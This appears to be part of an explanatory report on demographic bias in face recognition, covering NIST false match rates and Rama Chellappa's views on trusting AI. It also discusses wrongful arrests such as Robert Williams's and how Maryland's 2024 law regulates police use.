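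NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that a system normally has one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to the person in the picture.

Suppose every pair of women scores 0.1 higher than the equivalent pair of men, whether or not the two images show the same person. With thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.6 for women, both groups have the same true and false match rates, so the measured bias is zero. But a real system with a single threshold of 0.5 would wrongly match women much more often than men.

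The measure detects some differences in false matches. If only the different-person scores are higher for women, women need a stricter threshold, which lowers their true match rate. But the measure misses differences when same-person and different-person scores shift together. Because the papers' bias results all use this measure, they do not show whether PASS or D&D++ would make false matches more equal in use.

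The group's own work contains direct evidence of such a shift. Cavazos and colleagues, who included Carlos Castillo from Maryland, found that all four algorithms they tested, including A2017b, needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces than for Caucasian faces to reach the same false match rate. At a single threshold, A2017b would wrongly match East Asian strangers more often than Caucasian strangers.

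They also describe an earlier study by Krishnapriya and colleagues, in which two of four algorithms were more accurate on African American faces than on Caucasian ones when each group had its own threshold. But all four needed a higher threshold for African American faces to keep the false match rate the same for both groups. By the measure Chellappa's group uses, those two algorithms would seem to favour African Americans, although at a single threshold they would produce more false matches for African Americans than for Caucasians.

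### False match rates in current systems

NIST tests each commercial algorithm at one fixed threshold, so its results show what the group's measure can miss. The threshold gives an overall false match rate of 0.003%, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. NIST then compares good frontal portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) reports that the top algorithm of March 2025 wrongly matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. At those rates, 1,000 comparisons of different people would produce, on average, about 0.07 false matches in the first group and 20 in the second.

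Those are the extremes, but the broader averages also differ. Across the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Missed match rates varied much less. The documented wrongful arrests also resulted from false matches.

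Searches magnify the problem. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men. A search for a woman who is not in the gallery then has about an 18% chance of a false match, compared with less than 1% for a man, even though the gallery has fewer women.

The figure of 1 in 50 needs some caution. The Federation of American Scientists points out that narrow groups have fewer photographs, so their rates are noisy, and dividing one noisy rate by another makes the noise worse. Cameras and lighting may differ between countries. Some labels may also be wrong. If two photographs of one woman carry different names, a correct match counts as a false match. Such mistakes may be more common in some countries than in others.

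Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, though, because they would have to affect about one in 50 of the pairs labelled as different people. NIST also shows a similar pattern for another developer's algorithm, with about 1 false match in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The same labelling errors could affect both results, but chance quirks of one algorithm can't explain both.

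Brendan Klare, who led the work on IJB-A and is now chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is a factor of about 1.5. He may be seeing different conditions from NIST's, but the NIST results are better evidence because his company sells the technology and the report gives no data behind his figure.

NIST advises operators to set the threshold based on the group with the most false matches. This reduces false matches for that group without requiring a new network, but it increases missed matches for everyone.

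### Why the error rates differ

Researchers disagree about how much of the difference comes from training data. NIST blames developers for not training on diverse faces and for not training their algorithms to equalise false match rates. A 2011 study described by Cavazos and colleagues gives this view some support. It found that combined Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, while combined East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The researchers did not know what data the algorithms had been trained on, so training data is a likely but unproven explanation.

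Balanced training data does not seem to be enough to remove bias. *Distill and De-bias* cites work by Albiero and colleagues in which training on equal numbers of men and women failed to remove the gender gap. The group found a similar problem with skin tone. It tested ArcFace, without any remedy for bias, after training on BUPT-BalancedFace, which has equal numbers of images from four racial groups. ArcFace still recognised light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people, by 91.2% to 88.3% at a false match rate of 0.01%.

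However, balancing the number of faces from each demographic group doesn't ensure that the pictures are comparable. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Asian and Indian faces in BUPT-BalancedFace consistently appear larger than the others. Chellappa's group used this dataset for both remedies, so some of what its networks learned about skin tone may have been about how the pictures were framed.

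Image quality matters more for missed matches than for false ones. Underexposed pictures of dark skin lose detail, and a camera at the wrong height captures tall people at an angle. Critics say NIST's pictures are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that large differences in false matches appear even in good pictures, and that poor quality may increase or reduce them depending on the algorithm. Better cameras would therefore help with missed matches but not solve the false match problem.

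Hairstyle may explain part of the gender gap. Albiero and Bowyer found that hiding the hair in clean frontal photographs reduced the gap. Dhar and colleagues ran a rougher test of the idea on IJB-C with ArcFace, blanking out everything beyond the edge of the face because the dataset's varied poses made it hard to isolate the hair. This almost eliminated the gap at a false match rate of 0.1% but increased it from 4 points to 41 at 0.001%.

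Face shape is harder to separate from the other causes. Groups differ in facial structure as well as skin tone, and the Federation of American Scientists says it is unknown which features account for the errors. Researchers can't determine this from a dataset labelled only by skin tone, like IJB-C.

Developers can reduce the differences without fully explaining them. The Federation followed eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced all three ratios it examined, for region, sex and age. SenseTime's ratios had grown, and the other companies' results were mixed. Overall accuracy was improving over the same period, so a more accurate system does not necessarily have smaller differences between groups.

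## Chellappa's public position and the record of police use

In 2022, the year after his group published its papers on bias, Chellappa set out his views for a general audience in a book and two podcast interviews. He argued that AI deserves qualified trust, as long as developers measure its bias and disclose its limits, and a person makes the final decision. In each of the wrongful arrests described below, a person made the final decision but failed to catch the software's mistake.

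### Early work on surveillance

Chellappa was building surveillance systems long before he wrote about their risks. In December 2006 his team showed military leaders a system that analysed how people walked, according to the University of Maryland (2006). An unburdened walk is symmetrical, so the system alerted human guards when it detected uneven movement, which could mean that someone had tied a hidden object to an ankle. The team had also written face recognition software to work alongside it. The university suggested using the software to watch for "known terrorists, spies or criminals" and to identify strangers who kept appearing at sensitive places.

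An Associated Press story in the Taipei Times (2007) describes another demonstration. A student dropped a laptop case in a conference room and walked away, and a few seconds later the software marked the case as suspicious. In a second video, it raised an alert about a driver who walked from car to car looking in the windows. A security consultant quoted in the story worried about liability if a system wrongly tagged someone as a threat and the person missed a flight. Chellappa's quoted remark was about a technical limit. The cameras could not yet see under a jacket, and he called that ability "an eventual goal".

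### His argument in 2022

*Can We Trust AI?*, by Chellappa and the science journalist Eric Niiler, devotes one of its five chapters to face recognition, between the chapters on medicine and self-driving cars. Chellappa discussed the book on Singularity Radio's *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, recorded within days of publication, and on AI: Decodes the System, recorded around December 2022. His views on the public record are general. He does not discuss a wrongful arrest in either interview, or say whether police should stop using the technology.

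The host of Singularity Radio asked Chellappa whether he worried about governments using face recognition for surveillance. He said he was definitely concerned, because "a technology that doesn't work for all" is not going to be good. He then talked about bias and did not return to surveillance. He cited a 2018 study in which commercial programs that guess gender from a face did worse on people with dark skin. On the second podcast, he said this study had led his group to check its own system. But he cautioned that the people pictured had similar short hair, which might have confused the programs.

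Chellappa is reassured that researchers can measure bias in an algorithm. The same input always gives the same output, so they can vary the faces and see what changes. A person's answer may depend on mood, and he said nobody knows how to measure human bias.

That last claim is too strong. Psychologists have long measured how much better people are at recognising faces of their own race, and the 2018 test of forensic examiners measured people's errors directly. His claim is easier to defend for single decisions, since nobody can rerun a detective's choice with a different suspect.

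But much of the bias in police searches is also unmeasured. The Federation of American Scientists points out that researchers have no large collection of poor-quality photographs with known identities and demographic labels. Companies choose whether to enter NIST's tests, which do not use the galleries that police search.

Chellappa also said that zero bias is unattainable, because the only way to avoid every error is to make no decisions. This is a good argument against expecting zero errors, but equal error rates are a different goal. A system that misses 5% of men and 5% of women makes mistakes but has no gender bias by his group's own measure. PASS closed the gender gap at one setting, though it reduced accuracy. It is harder to decide how much accuracy to give up, and for which groups.

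Chellappa said that developers should state how much bias remains and let the user decide whether to use the system. In policing, however, the user is a detective, and a mistake harms the suspect. A detective who knows that a system makes more false matches for women still cannot tell whether a particular match is false.

### Disclosing what a system cannot do

Chellappa compared disclosure to the warnings on medicines. Nobody can test a drug on eight billion people, so the maker tests it as well as possible and lists the side effects. He said that if vehicle detection software fails in rain, the developer should say so in advance, although he expected some people to use it in the rain anyway.

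The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, and found that it matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, rather than the 99% that the company's documentation recommended for police work. Users therefore got the lower threshold unless they changed the setting themselves.

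In another case described by the Federation of American Scientists, police searched with a poor surveillance image and got no results. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so he searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead. The Federation suggests that software could estimate whether an image is good enough for a reliable match, and that rules could forbid searches with images that fall below that standard. Such a rule would have more effect than a warning in a manual, but it would not have stopped the detective, because the photograph of Harrelson was presumably clear enough to pass.

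Chellappa also wanted developers to be open about their training data. He criticised systems built from faces that companies had collected from the web without regard to consent. Clearview, one of the services most widely used by US police, says it has more than 70 billion images from the internet.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft of watches from a shop about a year earlier. Williams recounts in Common Dreams (2021) that police had sent the Michigan State Police a blurry, shadowy image from surveillance footage the shop provided.

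The state's software returned 243 possible matches. An old driving licence photograph of Williams ranked ninth, according to CBS News (2021). An analyst sent it to Detroit as an investigative lead only, which meant it was not enough to justify an arrest.

Detroit police had no eyewitness. They showed the footage to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photographs. This identification added almost no evidence, because the employee was judging from the same poor footage the software had used. The police did not check Williams's alibi before they arrested him.

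Williams says he spent the night on the concrete floor of an overcrowded cell, and that no one would tell him what crime he was accused of. Connecticut Public (2020) reported that when officers showed him the pictures, he held one up to his face and said he hoped they didn't think all Black people looked alike. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

James Craig, the police chief at the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that face recognition had not failed. He was right that the detective had treated a lead as proof. But police looked at Williams only because the software had listed him among 243 candidates. Almost all of those candidates had to be wrong, and the software had ranked eight of them above him.

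Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit police must now find corroborating evidence before they put someone identified by face recognition in a line-up, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Under that rule, police would have needed other evidence before asking the insurance employee to confirm the match.

### Other wrongful arrests

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard that he did not commit. Face recognition software had returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Police then steered the guard towards identifying Gatlin, and later admitted that this was improper. CaraComp's *Facial St. Louis Lawsuit* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells face recognition, reports a new lawsuit alleging that nobody double-checked the match.

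A white grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home. Most of the people in the documented cases are Black, which fits the higher false match rates for Black people. But her case shows that police using a system with equal error rates would still jail some innocent people.

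The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented US wrongful arrests by March 2026. The ACLU of Georgia puts the number at more than a dozen. Marketplace's *How facial-recognition technology can lead to wrongful arrests* counted five in April 2023 and noted that secrecy about police use makes the true number hard to know.

All these figures are therefore minimums, and they can't be turned into an error rate. New York police made 2,878 arrests resulting from face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody has published how many of those people were innocent.

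### Why a human check is not enough

Chellappa said on Singularity Radio that "the humans have to be the final arbiter". He compared AI to cricket's ball-tracking technology, which can overrule an umpire. He would not give AI that power in fields where experience matters, such as medicine, and wanted experts to make decisions together with the software.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that human confirmation of the result is not enough, partly for the reasons found in the experiments on human reviewers. Many of the people who confirm face matches, including victims, shop employees and ordinary detectives, have no training to draw on, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI diagnosis has years of it.

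A line-up makes this worse, because an innocent person returned by a search will probably resemble the culprit more than anyone else in the line-up does, so an honest witness is likely to choose them. The ACLU of Maryland made this argument in The Baltimore Banner and wants the state to forbid arrests based on a match followed by a line-up. Examiners and algorithms were accurate together in the 2018 test because their judgments were independent, and the witness's choice is not independent of the search.

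In New York, a specialist unit checks the quality of the image and reviews the matches, and officers may treat a match only as a lead. Police still arrested Trevis Williams after the software returned him as a possible match and the victim picked him from a photo line-up. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

His height should have prevented the arrest. Evidence unrelated to the face should also have prevented the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, whom police held for 11 hours over a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and footage showed that the suspect was not.

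This also answers a commentator quoted by the Federation, who argued that a simple rule requiring extra confirmation would probably remove most of the risk of discrimination. Such a rule could help a great deal if it required evidence unrelated to the face, such as an alibi or a physical description. Comparing the same two faces again is a much weaker check, even when a trained examiner does it. The FBI requires both a trained examiner and corroboration.

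### Regulation and the Maryland law

Chellappa wanted different rules for different fields. He said medical AI should be evaluated the way drugs are, and cars should need certification, with federal investigators looking into accidents. He described how regulators grounded Boeing's Max aircraft after crashes, and questioned whether they should have let Boeing handle so much of its own certification. He also said government agencies need staff who understand AI well enough to check what companies sell them.

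Police face recognition has no federal system comparable to drug regulation, which acts before a product goes on sale. In late 2022 Chellappa said it was in "a kind of limbo", with no federal regulation and cities taking different approaches. Federal regulators have acted against a private user, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, but only after years of harm. They banned it from using face recognition in its stores for five years because bad matches had led employees to confront customers and search an 11-year-old girl.

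Chellappa said he had served with police chiefs, prosecutors and the ACLU on a committee that Charles Sydnor, a Maryland state senator, set up to write rules for police use of face recognition. Sydnor's *Testimony Regarding SB 762* (2022) describes a group of 14 that met more than ten times over five months. The group's bill would have allowed searches only for certain serious crimes and required the state's supplier to let others test its software for accuracy and to reduce differences between demographic groups. Chellappa attributed the bill's failure partly to disagreement over auditing.

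Maryland passed a later version in 2024, and it took effect that October. Parker (2024), in *Inside Maryland’s Regulations for Facial Recognition Technology*, calls it by far the most comprehensive of 13 state laws restricting police use. The Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 182* includes these rules:

- Police may use face recognition only to investigate listed crimes, such as violent crimes, human trafficking and stalking.
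- They may not use it to identify people live.
- A match cannot be the only basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. It needs independently obtained evidence to support it.
- A trained person must independently verify the match.
- Prosecutors must tell the defence that police used the technology.
- Police agencies must audit their compliance every year.

The law would probably have prevented the search that led to Robert Williams, because ordinary theft is not on the list. Gatlin's case involved a brutal assault, so he would have had to rely on the requirement for independent evidence. The law does not rule out using a line-up as that evidence. It bars police from telling a witness beforehand that face recognition identified the suspect, but the witness would still see someone chosen for resembling the culprit. Detroit's rule is stricter on this point.

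Maryland's 2024 law requires audits but omits the 2022 bill's requirement for accuracy testing across demographic groups, which was the part closest to Chellappa's own research. The audits check whether police followed the rules, so an agency could pass every one while using a badly biased algorithm.

Sydnor told The Baltimore Banner that he saw the law as "more of a floor than a ceiling". The NAACP Legal Defense Fund opposed it, while the Baltimore County prosecutor and a coalition against sexual assault supported it, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup*.

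Other places have stricter rules. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant for face recognition searches, and San Francisco and Boston have banned police from using the technology. In February 2026, Maryland legislators heard a bill on police use of face recognition with pictures from home security cameras. The state's public defender opposed it as an expansion of police powers, according to Maryland General Assembly records.

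### The arguments over a moratorium

Nate Freed Wessler of the ACLU told Marketplace that police should "walk away" from face recognition. Some members of Congress have proposed a nationwide moratorium on government use unless Congress explicitly authorises it. The wrongful arrests support their case, especially those made despite written safeguards.

Chellappa's best reply is to ask critics what they are comparing AI with. Without the software, police still depend on witnesses and their own hunches, and innocent people still go to jail. He thought people judge AI more harshly than they judge each other, and that AI needs time to improve.

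The comparison is fair, but it leaves out how the software changes who becomes a suspect. A search can put anyone in the gallery under suspicion, however far away they live. Without the software, a detective in North Dakota would have had no reason to think of a grandmother in Tennessee. A moratorium would also give developers time to improve the technology while police are not using it on suspects.

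Supporters of police use point to the crimes it has helped solve. The Security Industry Association's *Issue* page on face recognition describes the case of a 15-year-old girl in Pennsylvania who was sexually assaulted by a man she had met online. Police searched a state database with one of his profile pictures, and she identified a likely match among the results. Officers investigated further and searched his home, and he later confessed. Police in New Delhi have used the technology to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

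A trade association will choose its best cases, and those cases do not show how many crimes police would have solved without face recognition. Still, a total ban would give up real benefits. The Pennsylvania case began much like a wrongful arrest, with a witness choosing from a set of similar faces, but the girl had met the man and the police kept investigating. Searches for missing children also carry less risk, because a false match is less likely to put someone in jail. Maryland's law exempts these searches from its restrictions.

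Chellappa's position does not answer the objection that accurate surveillance can also do harm. Baltimore police used face recognition to monitor protests after Freddie Gray's death in 2015, according to Government Technology. Sydnor warned in his 2022 testimony that this could discourage people from protesting, since anyone who attended might end up in a permanent line-up. The ACLU of Maryland wants to ban face recognition surveillance of live or recorded video.

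In some cases, greater accuracy would make the harm worse. The Chinese government has used face recognition widely to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A system that recognised Uyghur faces as reliably as any others would come closer to Chellappa's ideal of working for everyone, but it would also make Uyghurs easier to track.

The systems Chellappa's team demonstrated in 2006 and 2007 were meant to pick out suspicious people as they walked past a camera. Maryland now forbids its police from using live face recognition to identify people in criminal investigations. In the 2022 interviews, Chellappa did not say whether he would support such a ban.
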